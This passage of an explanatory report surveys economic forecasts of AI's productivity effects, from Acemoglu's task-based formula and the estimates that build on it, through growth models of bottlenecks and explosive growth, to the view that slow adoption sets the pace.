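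Much of this increase had already appeared in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), which updated the assumptions about adoption. It estimated gains of 0.4–1.3 points in labour productivity, or about 0.3–0.9 points of TFP, for the countries most exposed to AI, such as the United States and the United Kingdom. The estimated gains in several other G7 countries are up to 50% smaller because their mix of industries is different and the authors assume slower adoption there.

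#### The IMF, the ECB and Penn Wharton

Cunningham summarises three more forecasts that use Acemoglu's approach. Misch and colleagues at the IMF (2025) expect AI to raise productivity in Europe by about 1% over five years, or 0.2 points a year. Cunningham lists the same inputs for this forecast as for Acemoglu's, but those would give only about 0.7%, so the 1% figure probably comes from a scenario with higher inputs. Misch and colleagues also estimate that regulation could reduce Europe's gains by more than 30% if it halved AI exposure in the areas it covers.

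In a paper for the European Central Bank (ECB), Antonin Bergeaud had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 assess 16,937 tasks in 220 professions. His baseline forecast for the euro area is a productivity gain of 3.5% over ten years. The gain falls to 2.9%, or 0.29 percentage points a year, after he adjusts for each country's readiness to use AI and its broader productive capacity.

Alex Arnon's 2025 forecast for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, shows most clearly that the formula gives a level effect. Arnon assumes that 40% of GDP is exposed to AI, keeps the 23% figure, and assumes that the saving on labour grows from 25% to 40%. The forecast is that AI will raise productivity by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. AI's contribution to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then fades as fewer firms are left to adopt it.

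#### Goldman Sachs and Merali

Briggs and Kodnani (2023) of the investment bank Goldman Sachs instead judged which work activities AI could do in more than 900 occupations. They assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half the tasks, and assist them where it could do 10–49%. They concluded that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years after businesses had widely adopted it. Slow adoption would therefore delay the gain without making it smaller.

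*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) gives the highest estimate from Acemoglu's framework, a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years. Merali, an economist at Yale, allowed for continued improvement in AI models.

The table converts labour productivity to TFP by dividing by 1.5. The figures for Penn Wharton, the IMF, the ECB and Goldman Sachs are as Cunningham reports them.

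| Estimate | Place and horizon | Main inputs | TFP growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US, 10 years | 20% exposed, AI pays on 23%, saves 27% of labour | 0.07 (0.05 with hard tasks) |
| Penn Wharton | US, to 2035 | 40% exposed, AI pays on 23%, saves 25–40% | 0.15 |
| IMF | Europe, 5 years | Several scenarios for exposure and regulation | 0.2 |
| ECB | Euro area, 10 years | GPT-4's assessment of tasks, adjusted for each country | 0.29 |
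| *Miracle or Myth?* | US, 10 years | 30% saving, links between industries | 0.25–0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 10 years | 60% exposed, AI pays on 50%, saves 40% | 0.68 |
| Filippucci and colleagues (2026) | US, 10 years | 65 industries | Up to 0.9 |
| Goldman Sachs | US, 10 years from wide adoption | Replacement or assistance by occupation | 1.0 |
| Merali | US, 10 years | Savings that grow as models improve | 1.8 |

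These forecasts are not independent of one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Acemoglu's and Penn Wharton's estimates both use the 23% from a single study of computer vision, and it is also listed among the inputs to the IMF's. For another entry in Cunningham's table, economists at the Bank for International Settlements assumed, rather than estimated, a productivity boost from AI of 1.5 points a year, citing Goldman Sachs among others. They then calculated what this would do to output and inflation.

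### The most the formula can give

If AI affected every task in the economy instead of Acemoglu's 4.6%, with the same average saving of 14.4%, his formula would give a productivity gain of 14.4% over ten years, or slightly under 1.4% a year. Adding the usual investment response would bring growth in output per worker to about 2% a year.

A higher forecast than this requires a larger saving on each task. If AI did all work for free, the saving on labour would be 100% and the formula would give productivity growth of 53.5% over ten years, or 4.4% a year. None of the four inputs can exceed 100%, so their product can't either, which limits the forecast to a doubling of productivity in a decade, or growth of about 7% a year.

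But Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes, and these are large. If every task becomes 14.4% cheaper, the same resources produce 1/0.856 times as much, a gain of 17% rather than 14.4%. If costs fall by 53.5%, the gain is 115%, more than twice the 53.5% that the theorem gives.

When AI improves only some tasks, the error also depends on the elasticity of substitution between those tasks and the rest. The formula assumes that the economy keeps using tasks in the same proportions. The next table takes tasks that make up 20% of costs and compares a small improvement with a very large one:

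| | Tasks become 10% more productive | Tasks become 10 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.8% | 18% |
| Actual gain, elasticity 0.5 | 1.9% | 34% |
| Actual gain, elasticity 1 | 1.9% | 58% |
| Actual gain, elasticity 2 | 2.0% | 180% |

The elasticity hardly matters for the small improvement, but for the large one the actual gain ranges from about two to ten times the formula's answer. The formula is too low in every row because firms could always keep their old mix of tasks and collect the direct saving, so they change the mix only if doing so saves more. Other assumptions bias the estimate upward, for example that workers whose tasks AI takes over find equally productive work elsewhere.

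More capable AI could therefore close much of the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and the others in the table of forecasts, but it couldn't produce growth of 30% a year within this formula. Forecasts that high need a feedback loop, such as machines that produce more machines or AI that speeds up research, and the formula contains neither. Korinek and Suh's 18% a year, for instance, comes from a model in which machines accumulate and eventually do all the work.

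### Improving models, new products and science

Aghion and Bunel object that using the 23% figure for a ten-year forecast assumes AI will not get cheaper to use in that time. The exposure and savings figures have the same weakness, since they come from studies of models that are now several generations old.

To measure how much this matters, Merali gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks from their own professions, which took about 26 minutes on average. Some worked without AI, and the rest used one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. Each year of progress in the models reduced the time per task by about 8%. If that continued for ten years, tasks would take 57% less time than with today's models.

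The experiment supports the criticism of fixed inputs, but the 20% figure is much less certain than the direction of the effect. The 8% trend is only just statistically significant, and Merali extends it over a much longer period than he observed. AI also helped much less with tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. But participants could use the models only through a simple chat window, so the study may understate what AI can do on such tasks. Newer models produced better work on their own, but the work people produced with them did not improve, which suggests that people limit the gains.

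Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker tied to effective altruism, paid for Merali's study. The study's result is still far below explosive growth, as one would expect from Acemoglu's formula.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that Acemoglu claims to assess AI's effect on the whole economy but dismisses in a single sentence the most important ways AI could affect it. The formula counts only savings on tasks that people already do, so it omits new products and scientific discoveries that make later discoveries easier.

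Several of the forecasters acknowledge the same gap. Penn Wharton's estimate excludes new products and improvements in quality, and the IMF team looked only five years ahead because the framework doesn't capture longer-term transformation. Aghion and Bunel distinguish between AI that helps produce goods, which raises growth until every firm has adopted it, and AI that helps produce ideas, which could raise growth permanently. They leave out the second effect, so they say their estimate may be a lower bound. They are also cautious about how large that effect would be and when it would arrive. An AI system may propose millions of new materials, for example, but researchers still have to test them. A lack of competition among the companies that supply AI could also make the gains smaller.

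These omissions matter more over longer horizons. New drugs or materials that take ten years to reach the market would barely change a ten-year forecast but could dominate one for 2050. Acemoglu's number is therefore easier to defend as an estimate of cost savings over a decade than as a measure of AI's total economic importance.

### Acemoglu's reply

Acemoglu says his formula applies as long as AI's effects come from lower costs or higher productivity in individual tasks. But he told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that AI would help workers most by enabling them to do things they could not do before, and gave podcasts as an example of a new product that greatly expanded the demand for news. He still put the productivity gain at about 0.55% and the share of tasks that firms would profitably automate at about 5%.

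A month later he was more willing to change his estimate. In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026), he told Tyler Cowen that he would revise it "up a little bit, but not radically". He said models had advanced faster than he expected, but the applications ordinary firms need to use them had developed slowly. He added that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, might speed up work on those applications, and that ready-made products for small and medium-sized firms would be "a game-changer".

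Cowen asked whether half a percentage point a year was reasonable to expect, since productivity growth had risen by at least that much in the late 1990s. Acemoglu replied that he wished it were. He expects one or two years of very rapid growth within an otherwise unremarkable decade, as happened with earlier information technology. At his average saving of 14.4%, AI would have to affect tasks worth about 35% of GDP to add half a point a year, compared with the 4.6% in his paper.

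He accepts that much more capable AI would change his forecast. He told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", and he doubts that AGI is near because current models handle context and judgement poorly. His low forecast therefore depends partly on his view of how quickly AI will improve, which is also the subject of timeline models.

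## Growth theory in which unautomated tasks slow the economy

Acemoglu's formula works only for small changes, so it can't describe an economy in which machines do nearly all the work. Growth theorists have built models in which automation can spread to every job, including research, and in some of these models output eventually becomes infinite. Most of their forecasts for the next few decades are still modest because unautomated tasks, called bottlenecks or weak links, slow the economy. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between the two camps largely to these bottlenecks.

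### Steady growth from steady automation

Much of this work builds on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017), a conference paper that became a book chapter in 2019. It starts from a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. Income per person grows at *g*/(1 − α), where *g* is the rate of technical progress and α is both the share of tasks that machines do and the capital share. If technology improves by 1.3% a year, an increase in α from a third to a half would raise growth from about 2% to 2.6%. Firms have been automating work since the industrial revolution, so the model implies that growth and the capital share should both have risen, but in the United States both were roughly stable for most of the twentieth century.

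Aghion and his co-authors changed one assumption and set the elasticity between tasks below one. An example of this report's own shows how much difference that makes. Suppose an economy has two equally important groups of tasks, with outputs *X* and *Z*, and an elasticity of 0.5. Total output is then

*Y* = 2 / (1/*X* + 1/*Z*)

With 100 workers on each group and *X* = *Z* = 1, output is 1. Now suppose machines can produce unlimited *X*. The term 1/*X* disappears and output becomes 2*Z*, so further progress in *X* adds nothing. If the 100 workers who used to produce *X* stay idle, *Z* is still 1 and output has only doubled. If they move to the other group, *Z* rises to 2 and output quadruples.

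The movement of workers into the remaining tasks is what keeps the economy growing in the model of Aghion and colleagues. They suppose that firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The same number of people then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and once the economy has settled down, output per person grows at

automation rate / (1 − ε), where ε is the elasticity between tasks.

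If ε is 0.5 and firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks a year, output per person grows by 2% a year. After about 70 years, people do half as many tasks as before, with twice as many workers on each, and output per person has quadrupled, as in the example.

The capital share of income also stabilizes. Automation raises it by increasing the share of tasks that machines do, while Baumol's cost disease lowers it by shifting spending away from the things machines make, which is also why farming and manufacturing shrink as a share of the economy. In a simulation that starts with no automation, the capital share rises from zero to about a third and stays there, so workers keep about two-thirds of all income even as the share of automated tasks approaches 100%.

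The model therefore explains how a century of automation could leave growth unchanged, but Aghion and colleagues assume the pace of automation this requires without explaining it. They also note that if firms automate quickly enough relative to the rate of investment, the capital share can rise to 100%, and growth then no longer depends on labour.

### How much free software would add

Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have since put numbers on these bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, begin with an extreme case in which machines can do one group of tasks without limit and everything else stays as it is. If the group makes up a share *s* of GDP, output is multiplied by

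(1/(1 − *s*))^(ε/(1 − ε))

Software is about 2% of US GDP. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer. The formula gives these increases in GDP:

| Elasticity between tasks | Unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Unlimited cognitive work (33% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
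| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

According to Conversable Economist, Jones reaches the same 19% in a published article that assumes AI replaces half of all inputs. With that share, the formula gives 19% only if the elasticity is 0.2.

These figures are low partly because they are calculated as if nobody changes jobs. In the cognitive case, half of the workforce has nothing left to do. If those workers all moved to physical jobs, doubling the labour there without any new equipment, GDP would rise by about 48% instead of 19%, with an elasticity of 0.3. If firms also doubled the equipment used in the remaining tasks, GDP would rise by almost 140%. Jones and Tonetti don't make these calculations. Retraining office workers as electricians would take years, but much of the movement would probably happen over a few decades. Their figure for the cognitive case,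 which they give as 18%, is therefore better read as the immediate gain.

### When machines do research

Producing goods more cheaply gives a level effect unless automation keeps spreading. A lasting acceleration usually needs faster technical progress, so growth theorists add an *idea production function*, an equation that gives the rate of progress from research effort *R* and the existing stock of ideas *Q*:

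growth rate of ideas = *q* × *R*^λ / *Q*^(1 − φ)

Here *q* is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. If it is 1, doubling effort doubles the number of discoveries, and if it is lower, some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent 1 − φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and φ to −2, so 1 − φ is 3. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, research effort must rise eightfold (2³) to keep ideas growing at the same rate.

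When humans do the research, progress depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. If research effort rises by 1% a year, the stock of ideas eventually grows by a third of a percent a year.

AI could make research effort depend on the stock of ideas. In the simplest case, machines do all the research, and doubling the stock of ideas doubles their research effort. The growth rate of ideas is then proportional to *Q*^(λ − (1 − φ)). If λ is greater than 1 − φ, growth accelerates without limit, because each doubling of knowledge takes less time than the one before. If the two are equal, growth is constant, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down. With Jones and Tonetti's values, it slows sharply. Keeping growth constant would take eight times as much research effort after each doubling of knowledge, but effort only doubles, so the growth rate falls to a quarter of what it was.

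The result changes if ideas improve machines more than one for one. In Jones and Tonetti's more cautious scenario, a 1% increase in the stock of ideas makes machines about 4% better at their tasks. If research effort rose in the same proportion as machine quality, doubling the stock of ideas would multiply research effort by about 17. This exceeds the eightfold increase required, so growth would accelerate without limit.

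Research also has bottlenecks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Suppose machines could do nine-tenths of research tasks without limit, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks were 0.5, and all researchers moved to the remaining tenth. Research effort would rise 100-fold. But if the number of researchers then stayed constant and ideas got harder to find at Jones and Tonetti's rate, progress would return to its old pace once the stock of ideas had grown 4.6-fold. Research effort could grow indefinitely without more people only if the last tenth were automated too.

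Aghion and colleagues included automation of the production of both goods and ideas in the 2019 version of their chapter. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary, bottlenecks may hold growth back, but growth can explode if AI automates both completely.

### What automation contributed to past growth

To forecast how quickly bottlenecks might disappear, Jones and Tonetti first measured how quickly they had disappeared in the past. No statistical agency tracks the share of tasks that machines do, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and judge how far firms had automated each one over time. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Firms were automating about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

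They then used growth statistics to work out how quickly machines and people had each improved at their tasks. In private business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Productivity growth from everything other than that lead was roughly zero.

In this framework, automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. A farmer who replaces a threshing crew with an equally expensive combine harvester has saved nothing yet. The gain comes later, as combines improve while human threshing stays at the same level.

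Jones and Tonetti therefore calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving but firms had never used them for any new tasks after a certain year:

| Sector | Automation stops in | Actual TFP growth per year | Share of that growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2% | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3% | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7% | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.7% | 50% |
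| Software | 1987 | 1.8% | 50% |
| Computers | 1987 | 12.8% | 20% |

If machines had kept improving but had only done the same third of tasks, capital's share of income in private business would have fallen from about a third to almost nothing, instead of rising to 42%. Nearly all spending would have gone to the tasks left to people.

The weakest part of this analysis is the ChatGPT data, as Jones and Tonetti said in their January 2026 draft. If the true rate of automation were half ChatGPT's estimate, machines' lead over people in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the claim that automation drove most growth since 1950 would have little support. Changing the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.1 matters less, because the economy still loses 57% of its productivity growth.

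They have independent evidence that the elasticity is below one. Income from computers rose from about 3.7% of business output to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power became vastly more abundant. Nordhaus had found that computers' share of consumer spending rose in the 2000s, which suggests an elasticity above one for households. The business figure is probably more relevant to growth because it covers computers as an input to production.

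The exact elasticity between tasks is harder to establish. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly estimate an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks must be lower than that, because part of the replacement comes from moving tasks from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in January and 0.3 in March, citing the same survey of past estimates for a median of about 0.5 the first time and a mean of 0.3 the second.

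### Forecasts for 2040 and 2060

Jones and Tonetti put these measurements into a model in which better ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They ran it with two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In one, machines throughout the economy keep the 3.6-point lead over people that they have had in private business. In the other, they improve as they have in the computer industry, where the lead is 9.5 points. The March version gives these results:

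| | Machines improve as in the past | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend by 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The January draft used a higher elasticity. In that version, if the past pattern continued, output was 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. Coey quotes the 4% as an example of what economists expect. Both gains are small because growth rises by only a few tenths of a percentage point over several decades.

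In the other, faster scenario, growth reaches almost 10% in 2040, about five times the long-run US average. By May the forecast was higher. Slides for a talk by Jones show growth reaching 13%, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates that figure to 2040. Jones and Tonetti regard their two scenarios as extremes and expect a mix of both, so in the March version their range for growth in 2040 runs from slightly over 2% to nearly 10%. The fast scenario starts from growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual US rate, and to that extent it describes an economy that already differed from the real one.

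Jones and Tonetti also modelled three outcomes for the last few tasks: machines eventually do everything, 3% of tasks always need people, or the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If machines improve as they have in the past, growth follows almost the same path in all three cases for about 75 years, so the forecast for 2060 barely depends on whether AI will one day do every task. After that, growth explodes with full automation, but if 3% of tasks are left to people it falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work.

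### How close the slow scenario is to an explosion

Between these extremes, when the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, long-run growth depends on how strongly automation feeds back on itself. Jones and Tonetti measure this with an index, Φ, that they can estimate from data:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − ε)) / growth of total output

If Φ is above one, growth accelerates without limit. If it is below one, growth rises towards a ceiling. With people improving by 0.5% a year, firms automating 1.7% of remaining tasks and output growing by 3%, Φ is just under one. The table applies the formula to other elasticities and to the 4% automation rate of the computer-industry scenario:

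| Elasticity between tasks | Φ at 1.7% a year | Φ at 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

If automation continues at its past pace, whether growth eventually explodes depends on whether the elasticity is 0.3 or 0.5, and the evidence doesn't settle which. In January, Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 and found feedback strong enough for an explosion. In March, a more exact formula with an elasticity of 0.3 gave a Φ of 0.95, just below the threshold of one. If automation instead proceeds at the computer industry's pace, Φ is well above one for every elasticity in the table.

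Even a value of 0.95 implies long-run growth of 19% a year, just short of Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity. That figure assumes the population grows by 1% a year forever, since economic growth in this case is proportional to population growth and would eventually stop if the population stopped growing. Growth would also take an extremely long time to reach 19%, starting at 2% and reaching only 2.5% by 2075.

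The theory thus allows explosive growth but still predicts a small effect by 2060 if the elasticity and the automation rate are both low. A low elasticity makes the remaining human tasks limit growth more, and a low automation rate keeps those tasks in place for longer. With higher values for both, the same equations give a very different forecast.

### If machines can do everything

Korinek and Suh, whose scenario has growth of 18% a year, model what happens once the human bottlenecks are gone. They rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over increasingly complex ones. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, wages rise, stagnate or collapse depending on the scenario. Wages can keep rising if there is always enough work too complex for machines, but they collapse if human work has a maximum complexity, because machines eventually do all of it. Wages can fall before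 that point if automation frees workers faster than the economy builds new capital for them to work with.

Full automation doesn't produce 18% growth by itself. Once machines do all the work, and if they stop improving, Nordhaus's equation for the growth of output reduces to

investment share × output per unit of capital − depreciation.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, investment is 20% of output, capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. With these figures, an economy without workers would grow by only 3% a year (0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05). To reach 18%, each dollar of capital would have to produce about $1.15 of output a year instead of $0.40, or the economy would have to invest 58% of its output. The higher productivity is plausible for machines that replace people, since a robot that cost $50,000 and did $60,000 worth of work a year would be enough. But it is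 an additional assumption about the price of machines as well as their abilities.

Pascual Restrepo's 2025 paper on work and growth after AGI separates bottleneck work, which the economy must expand to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can do without. As computing power becomes more plentiful, firms automate all of the bottleneck work, and output then grows in line with computing power. People may keep some of the supplementary work. Their wages approach the cost of the computing power that could replace them, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Machines also end up doing nearly all the work in Jones and Tonetti's model, which differs from Restrepo's mainly in focusing on the decades before that happens.

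Trammell and Korinek revised their review of the conditions for an acceleration in 2026. For the models in this section, the outcomes differ as follows:

| Condition | Long-run growth |
|---|---|
| Some essential tasks always need people | Falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks |
| Human tasks shrink towards zero, with weak feedback from research (Φ below one) | Rises to a constant rate |
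| Human tasks shrink towards zero, with strong feedback from research (Φ above one) | Accelerates without limit |
| Machines do everything but stop improving | Constant rate, set by investment and the productivity of machines |
| Machines do everything and keep improving | Accelerates without limit |

All of these assume that land, energy and raw materials don't run short.

### How soon machines take over the last tasks

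Jones bases his case for a slow transition on history. His article lists technologies that transformed the US economy over 150 years, from electricity and the combustion engine to semiconductors and the internet. Many of them also automated parts of research, yet growth stayed near 2%. One interpretation is that these inventions kept growth from slowing, and that AI will do the same for a while longer. Jones calls this view pessimistic but possible. His slides also mention self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

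Individual jobs show the same pattern. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their work, and automating it made the rest more valuable. Jones contrasts radiologists with Uber drivers, whose wages would fall because AI could take over the whole job.

Even so, Jones believes AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also thinks weak links could make the risks arrive sooner, because a chain fails when any one link breaks. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system long before it makes the economy much richer.

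The blogger behind Bayesian Investor attended one of Jones's talks and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. He accepts the model and attributes nearly all of his disagreement to one input, the rate at which tasks are automated. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep caring for dementia patients, rewiring old buildings and running kindergartens for several decades. The blogger expects robots to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth depends on. He thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned in one task to others, and that the data behind Jones and Tonetti's automation rate, which end between 2017 and 2023, stop too early to show the effect.

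He is right that those data can't show whether the pace of automation has since changed. But his own date is no better supported, because it assumes that rapid progress on computer-based tasks will carry over to physical ones, even though he concedes that hardware still limits robots.

He also argues that the elasticity will stop mattering once people are no longer the weak link. This would be true if nothing else were scarce, but he expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and growth would then depend on how easily the economy could substitute other inputs for energy.

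## The view that adoption, and not capability, sets the pace

Whether growth follows Jones's forecast or Bayesian Investor's depends mostly on how quickly firms automate the tasks that people still do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this to take decades, even if AI soon becomes very capable, because diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, is slow. In the growth models, a bottleneck is usually a task that machines can't do yet. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider tasks that machines can already do but that firms, regulators and customers aren't ready to hand over.

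### From a capability to measured output

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out this view by dividing technological change into stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. People and firms adopt the product and learn to use it, and finally organisations and laws change to suit it. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster progress in research may do little to speed up the later stages.

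Unreliable models delay the step from method to product. Suppose an AI agent handles 70% of customer complaints correctly. If it always fails on the same kinds of complaint, the firm can send those to people and automate the rest. If it might fail on any complaint, someone has to check them all. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) reported that the accuracy of leading models had risen dramatically over about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

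Even a good AI product may save little until firms reorganise. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, testing the result, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI made coding instant and free, an engineer could finish at most 50% more projects until the firm changed how it did the rest of the work. Some gains also cancel out. AI makes lawsuits easier to file, which creates more work for lawyers on both sides without necessarily making their clients better off.

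Regulation and liability can delay adoption even longer. A hospital that wants AI to read scans has to deal with medical-device rules, insurers' payment codes and state licensing boards. AI Frontiers adds that US law doesn't settle who pays if the software misses a tumour. Narayanan estimates that clinical trials for new drugs take 10–15 years, and faster discovery wouldn't shorten them.

### How long earlier technologies took

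Steam, electricity and computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. An article from the IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his engine. At first, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to affect overall productivity.

The standard account of electricity's slow adoption is "The Dynamo and the Computer", a 1990 paper by the economist Paul David. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s. At first, factory owners replaced a central steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove every machine,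 which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the factory in the order of production. That often required a new building when the old one still worked. Narayanan uses the same example to explain his framework to O'Reilly, a technology publisher.

Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s.

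| Technology | Starting point | Large productivity gains | Delay | What had to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | After 1830 | About 60 years | Workers moved into factories |
| Electricity | Edison's power station, 1882 | 1920s | About 40 years | Factories rearranged production |
| Computers | First microprocessor, 1971 | Mid-1990s | About 25 years | Firms reorganised office work |

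The length of each delay depends on where one starts counting. The delay for computers is about 50 years if measured from ENIAC, which was completed in 1945. With the starting points in the table, each delay is shorter than the one before, so history is better evidence that there will be a lag for AI than of how long it will last.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described the problem in a 2021 paper, "The Productivity J-Curve". Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the firm's work around AI. Output falls to 90, and measured productivity falls by 10%, because statisticians count the ten workers' hours but not the new way of working they created. If output then rises to 110, measured productivity grows by 22%, although the firm is only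 10% more productive than at the start. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like a J.

After correcting for unmeasured investment connected with computers and software, the three economists estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% above the official level. Nordhaus's test for mismeasurement would not have detected all of this gap, because it covered understated improvements in the technology itself but not the unmeasured work of reorganising around it.

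Weak productivity growth in AI's early years is therefore consistent with either a small eventual effect or a large one that firms are still preparing for. But the J-curve can explain weak figures only for a while, since the investment has to pay off at some point.

### A timeline without a growth model

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, without using a production function, estimating GDP or assigning probabilities. They expect transformative effects "on the timescale of decades" but decline to describe 2035 or 2045 in detail, because they think the outcome depends on what people and institutions choose to do.

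Their forecast doesn't depend on AI progress slowing. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that a disappointing model shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it. This separates them from Acemoglu, whose low estimate depends partly on doubts about what AI will be able to do. It also makes their view hard to test against news about AI models, because the relevant evidence is how quickly people adopt the models and what they use them for.

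Slow diffusion doesn't by itself imply slow growth, because the result also depends on how large the eventual gain is:

| Eventual gain in output | Spread over 10 years | Spread over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8% a year | 0.6% a year |
| Double | 7.2% a year | 2.3% a year |
| Tenfold | 26% a year | 8.0% a year |

Someone who accepts a delay of decades could therefore agree with Cowen's forecast of an extra half a percentage point of growth a year, or expect much faster growth than the United States has ever experienced. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the industrial revolution, which suggests that they expect a large eventual gain. Their framework rules out explosive growth in the next few years, but because they don't estimate the size of the eventual gain, it gives little basis for predicting growth in the 2040s.

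### What changed by November 2026

The essay's successor, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), announced a research organisation, STABL. The three researchers chart views of AI by whether people take its transformative potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, and defenders of existing institutions take only the obstacles seriously. The researchers want to do both. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects.

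Most of this was already in the 2025 essay, including the description of AI as transformative. The largest change concerns recursive self-improvement (AI that automates AI research), which the original essay barely discussed. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they thought the field was nowhere close to it, and that it would not lead to superintelligence because the obstacles lay outside the AI systems. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. By July 2026 Narayanan was telling researchers that the framework held "unless and until" there was a discontinuity such as self-improvement. In November, the first item on STABL's research agenda was measuring progress towards self-improvement.

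The 2025 essay used obstacles mainly to explain why AI's effects would be slow and manageable. In 2026 Kapoor and his co-authors treat them as problems to fix. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and how regulators might change. If this work succeeded, AI's benefits would arrive sooner and their own forecast of slow change would be less accurate.

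### Whether AI can shorten the delay

AI can help with some of the work of adopting AI, whereas electric motors couldn't redesign a factory. AI Frontiers suggests that AI could automate compliance work and speed up regulatory approvals. AI also needs less new equipment than electricity did. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, points out that AI runs on existing digital infrastructure and that people can use it by typing or speaking, whereas electricity took over 30 years to spread from cities to farm households.

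One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples shows that a barrier to adoption can fall quickly. For nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. OpenAI then had ChatGPT choose the model automatically, so users didn't have to learn anything, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. This kind of shortcut works best where the main obstacle is habit or inconvenience, rather than something a software update can't remove, such as a hospital's liability for a missed tumour.

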